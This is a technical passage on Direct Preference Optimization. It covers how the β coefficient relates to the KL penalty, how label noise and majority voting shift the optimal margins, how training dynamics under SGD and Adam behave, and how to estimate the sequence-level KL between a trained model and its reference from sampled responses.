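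The gradient of the KL is thus the gradient of a squared penalty on margins, like DPO's penalty but with on-policy samples as the pairs. In *VarGrad*, a paper on approximating difficult probability distributions, Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020) proved the equivalent statement that the gradient of half the variance of the log-ratio equals the gradient of the KL, provided that the samples stay fixed during differentiation. Tang and colleagues have ρ²/2 instead of ρ²/4 because their derivation loses a factor of 2, but this doesn't affect their conclusion.

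If the dataset pairs were on-policy samples, the DPO penalty (β²/8)·E[ρ²] would have the gradient (β²/2)·∇KL. The preference term also takes a familiar form when reward gaps are small. The Bradley–Terry probability of preferring y₁ is then about 1/2 + (r₁ − r₂)/4, and the same multiplication as above gives ∇E[ρ] ≈ ∇E_π[r]. Putting the two together,

∇L_DPO ≈ −(β/2)·∇(E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)).

The expression in parentheses is the RLHF objective J. A DPO step would then point in the same direction as an RLHF step, with β as the true weight on the KL penalty.

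These conditions nearly hold at the start of training if the dataset responses came from π_ref, because the model is still π_ref. They fail as the model's outputs change, because the dataset stays the same. The penalty then measures drift on responses that the model may no longer generate.

In the first section's example with three responses and a known reward, the penalty ρ²/4 and the true KL of the optimal policy quickly come to differ as β falls, even though the data cover everything. Averaged over pairs sampled from the reference, the penalty is 0.18 nats at β = 1, and the KL is also 0.18. At β = 0.5 the penalty is 0.72 and the KL is 0.69, but at β = 0.1 they are 18 and 2.30, so the penalty overstates the KL. In the second section's example, with an uncompared response C, the penalty can instead understate the KL, because it is the same for every minimizer, however large its KL.

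Tang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a one-dimensional example. The reference is a mixture of three bell curves centered at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, with weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The policy is the same mixture shifted by an amount c. The dataset distribution has three narrower peaks at random positions between −1 and 1. Both the penalty and the KL are zero at c = 0, where the policy matches the reference, but the penalty also has other local minima, some far from c = 0. Gradient descent on the penalty could settle in one of these without reducing the KL.

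This can happen when peaks overlap. Suppose the dataset points lie near 0 and 0.8, and the policy has shifted by c = 0.8. Two of its peaks coincide with two reference peaks, so the log-ratios at the data are only about −0.29 and +0.29, and the penalty is small. But the policy's third peak is at 1.6, where the reference density is lower than the policy's by a factor of about e^32. The policy puts 30% of its samples there, so the KL is about 9.6 nats.

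The example is weaker as a model of DPO training, because training starts at c = 0, where the penalty is lowest, so the penalty alone would never move the policy away. The example does show that the penalty may not bring the policy back once the preference term has moved it some distance. In their summarization experiments, Tang and colleagues likewise found that the penalty and the KL rose together when β was large but were much less closely related when it was small.

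### Labels that never conflict

Azar and colleagues point out that a single label per pair creates false certainty. If 80% of people prefer one response to another, the observed win rate after one label is either 100% or 0%. With three labels, all three still agree 52% of the time.

With such labels, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin ρ grows, since its slope, −β·σ(−βρ), is negative at every margin. The squared loss (βρ − 1)² is smallest at ρ = 1/β, so minimizing it reduces any larger margin. The hinge loss also stops increasing the margin at 1/β, but it doesn't reduce larger margins.

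RLHF has the same problem in principle, since a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to unanimous labels should produce infinite reward gaps. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this in practice because developers regularize the reward model, so it underfits the labels and the gaps stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it can't avoid the problem this way.

To demonstrate the difference, they trained a policy that chooses among three actions, a, b and c, with one adjustable logit per action. The dataset had one label for each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. They ran the Adam optimizer for 18,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and repeated each run with ten random seeds. With DPO, the policy converged to always choosing a at every regularization strength they tried. With IPO, it stayed near the reference when regularization was strong. Tang and colleagues repeated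 the experiment with six losses at β = 1. The policy converged to always choosing a under the DPO, exponential and Savage losses (the Savage loss also has a fading slope). It stayed closer to its uniform reference under the three losses that stop at z = 1.

IPO's target for all three margins is 1/β, but they can't all reach it because the margin of a over c is the sum of the other two. The loss is lowest when the margins are 2/(3β) for a over b and for b over c, and 4/(3β) for a over c. At β = 1, this gives probabilities of 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15 for a, b and c, and a KL of 0.13 nats from the uniform policy. A policy that always chooses a has a KL of log 3, or 1.10 nats.

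Another experiment is supposed to show that DPO drives an action's probability to zero if the action never wins a comparison. But the dataset, as printed, contains only a beating b and b beating a. Action c doesn't appear, so its logit has zero gradient and its probability shouldn't vanish. The reported result would make sense if the data also included a comparison that c lost.

IPO's finite target does not bound the KL either. Azar and colleagues show in an appendix that IPO's squared loss also has infinitely many minimizers when the data leave out one of three actions.

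### One pair over time

Since the DPO minimum is at infinity, the useful quantity is the margin after a given amount of training. A single pair is simple enough to solve exactly. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, the margin grows at a rate equal to the downward slope of the loss:

dρ/dt = β·σ(−βρ) = β/(1 + e^(βρ)).

With u = βρ this becomes (1 + e^u)·du = β²·dt. Integrating from u = 0 at t = 0 gives

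u + e^u − 1 = β²t.

For a real model, t corresponds to the number of steps times the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient of ρ with respect to the parameters. The table gives the margin in nats at three values of t.

| β | t = 100 | t = 10,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.38 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 4.57 | 9.21 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 4.43 | 45.7 | 92.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 44.3 | 457 |
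| 0.001 | 0.05 | 4.99 | 443 |

At t = 10,000, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the margin about fivefold, as the usual reading of β suggests, but lowering it again to 0.01 slightly reduces the margin. The gradient carries a factor β, so a smaller β lets the margin grow further before the push fades but also makes it grow more slowly. At β = 0.1, u is 4.6 and the push has nearly faded. At β = 0.01, u is 0.44 and most of the push remains. The β = 0.01 run is therefore gaining margin about four times as fast as the β = 0.1 run at this point, and overtakes it at about t = 10,500.

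For any stopping time, one value of β gives the largest margin. Maximizing the margin, u/β, along the solution gives u = 2 and β = 2.9/√t. At t = 10,000, the margin peaks at 69 nats when β = 0.029. With 100 times more training, the peak occurs at a β ten times smaller.

Kruzhilov reached a similar curve by assuming that training effectively stops when the slope of the loss falls below a tolerance τ. The final margin is then (1/β)·log(β/τ − 1) when β is above 2τ, and zero otherwise because the slope is too small even at the start. It peaks near β = 4.6τ. The final KL in his runs at several values of β, mentioned in the first section, follows this shape. He trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The gradient at the first step was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. The final KL was 0.83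 nats per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, and the model barely moved at values of β smaller than these.

The margin reached under the squared loss also depends on training time. At β = 0.01 and t = 10,000, gradient flow on (βρ − 1)² reaches a margin of 86 nats, almost twice DPO's 44, because its target of 100 nats is far away and its initial slope is four times as steep. The constant in front of the loss affects the speed of training too. Azar and colleagues write the loss as τ·(ρ − 1/(2τ))², where their τ is β/2, and Kruzhilov lists a version without the leading factor. For a target margin of 10 nats, the initial slope is 0.2 in Tang and colleagues' form, 1 in Azar and colleagues' and 20 in Kruzhilov's. All three have the same minimum, but SGD at the same learning rate would approach it at very different speeds.

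### Many pairs at once

In a real dataset, thousands of pairs share parameters. Sasaki and Sato (2026) analyze this case in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* by assuming that each margin changes linearly with the parameters, which is reasonable for small updates. DPO then becomes logistic regression with the gradient of each pair's margin as its features. They also assume that some parameter change would make every margin positive, so the labels don't conflict.

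Under these assumptions the parameter change grows without limit, and its direction converges to the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for an update of a given length. β does not affect this direction because it multiplies every pair's features equally. As with a single pair, if W(t) is the parameter change at time t for β = 1, the change for any other β is W(β²t)/β, so β changes only the speed and scale of the path.

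The researchers also measured how much each pair contributed to the update. With 1,000 pairs and GPT-2, a small older language model, the top tenth of pairs accounted for about 11% of the total contribution early in training and 40–44% after 1,000 epochs. In models with seven to eight billion parameters, a small subset of pairs dominated within three epochs. Most pairs reach large enough margins that they stop contributing, while the difficult ones continue to drive the update. The linear assumption can't hold forever, so the limiting direction is better evidence of what keeps the model moving than of where a long run would end.

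### What Adam changes

Most developers train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each parameter's average recent gradient by the root mean square of its recent gradients. The factor β appears in both and cancels, unless gradients are so small that a constant in the denominator, normally 10^(−8), becomes important. Kruzhilov estimated that at the start of training this constant halves the step at a β of about 6.5 × 10^(−7) for Qwen3-4B and 1.1 × 10^(−5) for the language model Mamba-2. In his AdamW runs on Qwen3-4B with β at or below 10^(−6), the loss stayed near log 2 and the KL near zero. At ordinary values of β, from 0.01 to 0.2, the cancellation is almost complete.

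Kruzhilov proposes dividing the DPO loss by β to remove the factor explicitly. The solution to the single-pair problem then becomes u + e^u − 1 = βt. At t = 100, the margins are 4.6 nats for β = 1, 21.8 for β = 0.1 and 44.3 for β = 0.01, so a smaller β now always moves the model further. Adam probably has a similar effect, which would explain why the simple reading of β often gives the right order in practice. The margins still depend on t, though, and cannot exceed t/2 however small β is.

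Adam also weakens the saturation that is supposed to limit how far DPO moves the policy. If a gradient shrinks slowly, its running root mean square shrinks with it, so the step hardly changes. In the three-action experiment, a learning rate of 0.01 over 18,000 steps could move each logit by up to roughly 180, far more than a policy needs to become deterministic. That is probably why DPO reached the same policy at every regularization strength. In a language model, however, gradients from different batches partly cancel once most pairs have large margins, so the average gradient shrinks relative to its root mean square and the steps get smaller.

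### Stopping time as a regularizer

Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a way to limit overfitting in DPO. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, model it as a constraint on the policies training can reach. For gradient descent, stopping early amounts to limiting how far the parameters can move from their starting point.

Under gradient flow, the DPO loss can't fall by more than its starting value, which is log 2 for every β, so the parameters move by at most √(t·log 2), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. In the single-pair problem, this limits the margin to 83 nats at t = 10,000, compared with an actual maximum of 69 over all β. The limit depends on the learning rate and the number of steps but not on β. It applies to the parameters, but how much KL a given parameter change produces depends on the network.

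Agarwal and colleagues compared the logistic loss (DPO) and the squared loss (IPO) by training a 770-million-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. They chose β = 0.1 for DPO after trying three values, and showed IPO at β = 0.5. Both improved quickly at first, but the DPO runs peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the IPO runs held their performance. By the end, the average margin in the last batch was about 73 nats for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. IPO kept its pairs far closer to the reference, though still above their target of 2 nats. At a margin of 73 nats and β = 0.1, the gradient weight DPO gives a pair is about 0.1% of its starting value, so by then the loss had moved the model most of the way it easily could, though the collapse had started much earlier.

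The training loss is a poor guide to when to stop. The loss depends on β and ρ only through their product, so two runs can have the same loss and very different margins. Kruzhilov trained one model with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 10^(−3), and another with β = 0.02 and half that learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KLs differed by a factor of about three and their AlpacaEval 2 win rates by about 14 percentage points.

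In Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 summarization runs, the KL kept rising throughout a single epoch at a fixed β, so how far the policy moved depended on when training stopped. The runs that drifted furthest performed best after only 25% of the data, then got worse as the KL continued to grow.

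## Choosing β: an inverse temperature tied to the scale of the reward

With one label per pair, the DPO loss has no finite minimum, so how far the margins grow depends on how long the model is trained. When several people label the same pair and some disagree, the minimum is finite, and its location depends as much on the labels as on β.

### The best margin when labelers disagree

Suppose a share p of labelers prefers response A to response B, and let ρ be the margin of A over B. The expected DPO loss on this pair is

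L(ρ) = −p·log σ(βρ) − (1 − p)·log σ(−βρ).

Its slope is β·(σ(βρ) − p), which is zero when the predicted probability σ(βρ) equals p. Solving for the margin gives

ρ* = logit(p)/β, where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so it is 0 for an even split and 1.10 for a split of three to one. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive the same result for a pair's implicit reward gap βρ, whose value at the DPO optimum is logit(p) for every β. The choice of β therefore changes only how many nats of margin the model needs to express that gap.

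| Share preferring A | Logit | ρ* at β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 2.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 10.99 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 29.44 | 5.89 | 2.94 | 0.59 |

With p = 0.75, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by 3^(1/β). That factor is 3 at β = 1, 9 at β = 0.5 and about 59,000 at β = 0.1. If the reference produces A and B equally often, the trained model matches the labelers' 3-to-1 split at β = 1. Its preference for A is stronger than theirs when β is below 1 and weaker when β is above 1. At β = 0.1 it almost never produces B, although one labeler in four preferred it.

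A classifier's temperature divides its scores before they become probabilities, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that DPO trains a preference classifier in which β multiplies the scores, so β is an inverse temperature. In the formula for the optimal policy, π_ref·exp(r/β), β divides the reward and is an ordinary temperature. Raising β therefore makes the predicted preference more decisive for a given margin, while a given reward shifts the optimal policy less.

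This double role probably explains why the literature describes β in opposite ways. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) write in *β-DPO* that lower values allow more aggressive updates. According to *SP^2DPO* (2026), larger values enforce stronger updates and smaller ones keep the model closer to the reference. The first description is correct for the optimum, while the second fits only the early steps of plain gradient descent, where the gradient from each pair is proportional to β.

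The formula is still useful for datasets with one label per pair, because a network can't fit every pair separately. If it gives the same margin to a group of similar pairs, the best common margin is logit(p)/β, where p is the share of the group's labels that agree with the sign of the margin.

### What fixes the unit of reward

The optimal policy depends on the reward and β only through the ratio r/β. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) concludes that tuning the reward scale and the KL coefficient separately in RLHF is therefore redundant. Five reward scales and five coefficients, each a factor of ten apart, give 25 runs but only nine different ratios, and so only nine different optimal policies. Pitis also notes that no temperature can be the "right" one without a fixed reward scale.

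In DPO, the noise in the labels fixes that scale. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use a model in which a labeler perceives each response's reward plus a random error of size s, and picks the response that seems better. With errors from a Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing y₁ is

p = σ((r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/s).

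Doubling both the rewards and the noise scale s leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so choices determine only the reward gap divided by s. The Bradley–Terry model sets s = 1, which makes one unit of reward equal to one logit. If more careful people labeled the same responses, the reward gaps between those responses would be larger in these units.

The same ambiguity appears wherever people infer values from choices, and removing it requires a convention or extra information. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which infers how much weight a person gives to each of several rewards, requires the weights to sum to one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating a labeler's precision requires a calibration reward, whose values researchers already know. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone can't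 separate reward from Gaussian noise, and resolves this by adding the probabilities that a response's quality exceeds two fixed thresholds. Ordinary preference datasets don't include this kind of extra information.

Kruzhilov applies this to DPO. If λ is the KL coefficient a developer intends for rewards in some fixed unit, and s is the labelers' noise in the same unit, the coefficient in the DPO loss should be β = λ/s. The loss can identify only this ratio.

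Noisier labels call for a smaller β. Take two responses whose rewards differ by 2, and suppose the developer wants λ = 0.5, which makes the best margin 2/0.5 = 4 nats. Careful labelers with s = 1 choose the better response 88% of the time, and β = 0.5 gives the right margin. Careless labelers with s = 2 choose it 73% of the time, which is a logit of 1, so β = 0.5 gives a margin of only 2 nats. To get 4 nats, the developer has to lower β to λ/s = 0.25. Keeping β fixed as labels get noisier has the same effect as raising the KL penalty.

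β is therefore a price. In Zhao (2026), *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, β "prices movement away from the reference distribution", and the currency is logits of preference. At β = 0.1, a change of policy that costs one nat of KL is worthwhile if it raises the average reward by more than 0.1 logits, enough to turn an even contest into a 52.5% win rate. How many nats a given real improvement is worth depends on how consistently people recognize it, so β has no fixed meaning in nats.

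The best margin depends on the assumed shape of the noise too. Kruzhilov also writes the loss for Gaussian noise, replacing σ with the cumulative normal distribution. At p = 0.75, the best margin is then 0.67/β instead of 1.10/β, or 39% smaller for the same labels and β.

### Label errors and majority votes

Anything that makes labels more or less consistent changes the best margin, just as a change in β would. Suppose 95% of people prefer A to B, but the labeling process flips 10% of the labels at random. The share of labels that favor A becomes

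0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

The logit falls from 2.94 to 1.82, and the best margin at β = 0.1 falls from 29.4 nats to 18.2. Multiplying β by 1.62 with clean labels would give the same margin.

Majority voting works in the opposite direction. Suppose 75% of people prefer A, and the developers replace single labels with the majority choice of three people. A wins the vote if all three choose it or exactly two do, which has probability

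0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84.

The logit rises from 1.10 to 1.69, which has the same effect as dividing β by 1.54. The optimal margin at β = 0.1 grows from 11.0 nats to 16.9, even though people's opinions of the two responses haven't changed.

| Share of people preferring A | Share after 10% flips | Same as multiplying β by | Share after three-person majority | Same as dividing β by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
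| 0.55 | 0.54 | 1.25 | 0.575 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.844 | 1.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.993 | 1.67 |

The equivalent change in β depends on p, so no single adjustment of β can exactly undo either procedure. For flips, the difference is greatest on the clearest pairs. If everyone prefers A, a 10% flip rate lowers the observed share to 0.9, so the margin can't exceed 2.20/β however much better A is.

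Qu and colleagues correct for flips by weighting the labels instead. If labels for A get weight g⁺ and labels for B get weight g⁻, the best implicit reward gap shifts by log(g⁺/g⁻). In the example with p = 0.95, labels for A would need 3.1 times the weight of labels for B. Nobody knows the clean share in advance, so they train a small network to set the weights. They reward the network when the model's preferences stay the same after a prompt is translated from English to Chinese and back.

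Random labelers dilute the data in the same way as flips. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) assigns each crowd worker a reliability between −1 and 1. A worker who follows the Bradley–Terry model has reliability 1, a spammer who answers at random has 0, and an adversary has −1. If half the workers are spammers, a true share of 0.95 becomes 0.725, which has the same effect as tripling β.

Some data-cleaning steps are exactly equivalent to changing β. If developers collect three labels per pair and keep only the pairs on which all three agree, the odds of A among the kept pairs are the original odds cubed. The logit triples for every p, so the best margin is the same as if they had divided β by three. If they instead keep all three labels as separate training examples, the best margin doesn't change.

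Zhao writes that a large β makes training more sensitive to noisy labels, because it turns modest margins into confident predictions. At the optimum, however, a larger β makes the margin less sensitive to noise when the change is measured in nats. Flipping 10% of labels at p = 0.95 shifts the optimal margin by 11 nats at β = 0.1 and by 1.1 nats at β = 1, although the proportional change is the same.

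Conservative DPO, one of the variants Kruzhilov lists, also builds an assumed error rate into the loss by treating each label as wrong with probability ε. The margin that minimizes the loss is then finite even for a pair with a single label. It equals logit(1 − ε)/β, which is about 22 nats when ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1.

### Using the same β on another dataset

Suppose a developer finds that β = 0.1 works well on data where p is typically 0.95, then moves to data where p is typically 0.75. The best margin drops from 29.4 to 11.0 nats. To keep the margin at 29.4, the developer would multiply β by the ratio of the logits, 1.10/2.94, which gives β = 0.037.

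Whether to lower β depends on why the new labels are less consistent. If the labelers were careless, the responses differ in quality as much as before, and lowering β restores the intended trade-off. If the responses really are closer in quality, the smaller margin is correct, and lowering β would move the model too far in response to small differences. The preference data don't show which case applies. Kruzhilov similarly notes that a sweep over β can't separate a change in annotator noise from a change in the reward or KL scale.

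Wu and colleagues tested whether the best β depends on the data. Their "low gap" dataset was the dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues had used, in which the preferred and rejected responses are often similar. To make a "high gap" version, they replaced each rejected response with one written by a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They trained Pythia models for one epoch at several values of β and had GPT-4 compare the models' responses with the preferred responses in the test data. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33% on the low-gap data, but a higher β improved it on the high-gap data.

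This is what the formula predicts if the high-gap pairs have larger logits, since they would need a higher β to reach the same margin. But nobody labeled the high-gap pairs. The researchers assumed that the human-preferred response was better than the model's, so the labels are consistent by construction. The new rejected responses also came from a different source, which could change the best β for other reasons. The experiment is good evidence that a value of β doesn't transfer between datasets, but weaker evidence that label consistency is the reason.

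Mixing datasets creates the same problem within a single run. Suppose experts labeled half the pairs, with p = 0.95, and crowd workers labeled the other half, with p = 0.6, but the quality gap between responses is the same in both halves. At β = 0.1 the best margins are 29.4 and 4.1 nats, so the model moves about seven times as far on the experts' topics. If the network can't distinguish the two sources, it fits the pooled share of 0.775, which gives 12.4 nats for both.

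A single β assumes constant labeler noise, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that the noise varies with context. To account for this, Wu and colleagues reset β for each batch from the average implicit reward gap, and Lee and colleagues adjust it for each pair during training. *SP^2DPO* sets β for each pair in advance using a language model, and Khorasani and colleagues learn a noise scale for each prompt.

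### Response length

The margin is a difference of log-ratios, and each log-ratio is a sum over tokens. For p = 0.75 and β = 0.1, the best margin is 11 nats whether the responses have 20 tokens or 500. If the preferred response's log-ratio rises by half of that and the rejected response's falls by the other half, the average change per token has to be 0.27 nats in a 20-token response but only 0.011 nats in a 500-token response.

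Long pairs are also easier to separate, because log-probabilities add up over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token in preferred responses by 0.01 nats and lowers that of every token in rejected responses by the same amount, a pair of 500-token responses gets a margin of 10 nats and a pair of 20-token responses gets 0.4. At β = 0.1, the model then predicts the label with 73% confidence for the long pair and 51% for the short one. A β that works for one-sentence summaries therefore can't be expected to work for long answers, even if the labels are equally consistent.

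Khorasani and colleagues address this by dividing each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens and using a separate per-token coefficient, b. When both responses have n tokens, b acts like β = b/n in ordinary DPO. With b = 20, the equivalent β is 0.4 for 50-token responses, 0.1 for 200 tokens and 0.025 for 800. They warn that setting the two coefficients to the same number does not make the KL regularization equal. They also prove that differences in length variability alone can make a fitted noise scale differ between two prompts, so a method that infers disagreement from the margins can mistake length variability for noise.

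In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a reward model scored the length-normalized method's responses higher than those of matched DPO in 68% of comparisons on a 400-prompt panel and 65% on an 800-prompt panel. The length-normalized method's responses were shorter on average. The method also uses the strength of each preference and the learned noise scales, so these results don't show how much the length correction contributes.

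### Why β in DPO and the KL coefficient in PPO are not comparable numbers

PPO also has a coefficient on the KL, which papers often call β. The InstructGPT paper found that values around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best, while Wu and colleagues describe 0.1 as typical for DPO. Each β depends on the scale of its own reward, so these values don't show that DPO regularizes five to ten times as strongly.

In DPO, rewards are measured in logits of the dataset's labels, whereas in PPO they are in whatever units the reward model outputs. A reward model that fits the Bradley–Terry probabilities exactly would also output logits, but developers regularize reward models, which shrinks the gaps between rewards, and often rescale the output. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work shifted rewards to average zero for each prompt. This shift leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but dividing rewards by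 a constant changes it unless the KL coefficient is divided too. For example, if a reward model's outputs have a standard deviation of 2.5 logits and the developer divides by 2.5, a KL coefficient of 0.02 on the new scale is equivalent to 0.05 on the old one.

Developers can convert a PPO coefficient to logit units by calibrating the reward model. They fit a single factor k so that σ(k·(r₁ − r₂)) matches human choices on held-out pairs, then multiply the PPO coefficient by k. In the example above, k is 2.5 if the original outputs were true logits. The conversion is valid only if both methods use labels with the same noise and the same voting rule. If the PPO reward model learned from three-person majorities and DPO from single labels, their logits are not comparable.

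Even a perfect conversion matches only the nominal regularization. PPO's coefficient multiplies an estimate of the actual KL, but DPO's β does not, so a PPO run and a DPO run with exactly matched coefficients can still end at very different KLs.

### Setting β in practice

A sensible starting point is an estimate of how consistent the labels are. The simplest way to get one is to have a second person label a few hundred pairs independently. If a share p prefers one response, two labelers agree with probability a = p² + (1 − p)², which gives

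p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

Agreement of 68% corresponds to p = 0.8. With 500 pairs, the sampling error in the agreement rate puts p between about 0.76 and 0.83. This p is a typical value across pairs, since some will be nearly unanimous and others close to even. If the dataset contains majority votes, the developers should apply the voting formula to p before going further.

The next step is to compute the implied margin, ρ*. For p = 0.8 the logit is 1.39, so ρ* is 13.9 nats at β = 0.1, 4.6 at β = 0.3 and 1.4 at β = 1. Dividing ρ* by the combined length of the two responses shows whether the change is modest or extreme. For two 200-token answers, 13.9 nats is 0.035 nats per token, but for two 20-token summaries it is 0.35. Values of β that imply an implausibly large change per token are probably not worth a training run.

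A coarse sweep can then cover the remaining range in factors of about three, for example β = 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, with the same data and number of training steps. The sweep should use Adam or divide the loss by β, so that β doesn't also change the size of the updates. Since losses at different values of β aren't comparable, Kruzhilov computes a validation loss with β fixed at 1 for every run.

Held-out labels give a more direct check on whether a run reached the margin that its β implies. As with the reward model, developers can fit a factor b so that σ(bρ) matches the held-out choices. If the run reached the optimum for its β, b will be close to β. Suppose a run with β = 0.1 has margins of about 30 nats on held-out pairs. The model then predicts the labels with 95% confidence, but if labelers agree with it only 73% of the time, the fitted b is about 0.033. On those pairs, the policy has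 moved as far as an exact solution with β = 0.033 would. The model has probably overfitted its training labels, and stopping earlier may help more than raising β. If b were instead well above 0.1, the run would have ended before the margins reached their best values.

Developers still need to measure the result, because these calculations rely on ρ*, which describes only compared pairs. For each run in the sweep, they should estimate the KL from fresh samples and judge the quality of those samples. They can then pick the β with the best quality at an acceptable KL. If two values give similar quality, the run with the lower KL is usually safer, because its model has moved less far into text that no labeler has judged.

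## Estimating the sequence-level KL from samples

The KL from the reference is a sum over every response the model could write. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a maximum length of T, that sum can have V^T terms, so nobody can compute it exactly, as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) notes. But the KL is also an average over the trained model's own responses, and a few hundred responses are often enough to estimate an average. DPO training doesn't generate responses, so developers have to sample them separately to measure the KL.

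### The procedure

1. Choose a few hundred prompts that the model didn't train on, and use the same prompts for every model in the comparison.
2. Have the trained model write one response to each prompt at temperature 1, which means drawing each token from the probabilities the model actually assigns. Turn off top-p and top-k filtering, which discard unlikely tokens.
3. For each response, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens under the trained model, do the same under the reference model, and subtract. The difference is the log-ratio of that response.
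4. Average the log-ratios. This average is the KL estimate.
5. Divide the standard deviation of the log-ratios by the square root of the number of responses. This is the standard error, and the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

Statisticians call this a Monte Carlo estimate. It is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions.

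For example, suppose 256 responses have an average log-ratio of 20 nats and a standard deviation of 15. The standard error is 15/√256 = 0.94 nats, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 18.2 to 21.8. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 takes (15/0.5)² = 900 responses. The true KL is never negative, but a small sample can give a negative estimate. If the true KL is 2 nats and the standard deviation is still 15, about one set of 64 responses in seven will average below zero.

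Extra responses to the same prompt reduce the standard error less than extra prompts do. Suppose that the standard deviation of 15 combines a spread of 12 nats between prompts with a spread of 9 nats between responses to the same prompt (12² + 9² = 15²). One response to each of 256 prompts gives the standard error of 0.94. Eight responses to each of 32 prompts also make 256 responses, but the standard error is √(144/32 + 81/256), or 2.2 nats. A script that treats those responses as independent will report an interval less than half as wide as it should be. Averaging the log-ratios within each prompt and computing the standard error from the 32 averages avoids this error.

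### Exact KLs at each token

The Monte Carlo estimate uses only the probabilities of the sampled tokens. At each position, though, both models output a probability for every possible next token, and a better estimate can use all of them.

Let ℓ_t be the log-ratio of the token at position t, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of these terms, so

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_(y∼π)[Σ_t ℓ_t].

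Now hold the prefix fixed, meaning the prompt and all the tokens before position t, and average ℓ_t over the next token a:

D_t = Σ_a π(a|prefix)·log(π(a|prefix)/π_ref(a|prefix)).

D_t is the exact KL between the two next-token distributions. It has one term per vocabulary entry, perhaps 50,000, which is easy to compute. Averaging over the next token and then over prefixes gives the same result as averaging over everything at once, so ℓ_t and D_t have the same expected value. Summing over positions gives

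KL(π‖π_ref) = E_(y∼π)[Σ_t D_t].

The estimator samples responses as before, then adds up D_t along each response. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) derives it using Rao–Blackwellization, a standard technique that replaces a random quantity with its conditional average. The estimate can't be negative, because no D_t is negative. Only the next-token step is exact, so the prefixes still have to be sampled from the trained model.

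The extra computation is minor, because generating text already requires a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Storage can be a problem. For 900 responses of 300 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, each model produces 13.5 billion probabilities, or 54 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. A script with both models loaded can compute D_t as it goes, without storing the probabilities. When that is impossible, *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) studies substitutes that need less storage. One draws a few extra tokens at each prefix and averages over them. Another stores only the K most likely tokens and merges the rest into one. Merging tokens never raises a KL, so the second gives an underestimate.

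The formula for KL in terms of D_t gives the correct value, but developers should be careful about turning it into a training penalty. An early token affects which prefixes come later, so differentiating D_t with the sampled prefixes held fixed gives only part of the gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both explain this.

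### When the per-token sum has lower variance

Amini and colleagues state as a theorem that the per-token sum never has higher variance than the Monte Carlo estimate. This is false. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with two-token responses. The trained model writes "ax" or "bx" with probability 1/2 each, while the reference writes each of these with probability 1/4 and "bz" with probability 1/2.

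Both responses that the trained model can write have a log-ratio of log 2, so a single Monte Carlo sample gives the exact KL, 0.69 nats. In the per-token sum, D_1 = 0.14 because the reference starts with "a" a quarter of the time. After "a", both models always write "x", so D_2 = 0. After "b", the reference writes "x" a third of the time, so D_2 = log 3 = 1.10. The sum is therefore 0.14 or 1.24 with equal probability. It is correct on average, but its standard deviation is 0.55 nats.

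The proof is wrong because it gives each token position its own independent copy of the response and later replaces the copies with a single response, which ignores the correlations between positions.

To get the correct condition, let D be the per-token sum and let N be the log-ratio of the response minus D. N is the part that depends on luck in the choice of each token, and its average is zero. Then

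Var(log-ratio) = Var(D) + Var(N) + 2·Cov(D, N).

The per-token sum has lower variance unless Cov(D, N) is below −Var(N)/2. That happens when tokens with unusually high log-ratios tend to lead to prefixes where the models agree, as "a" does in the counterexample.

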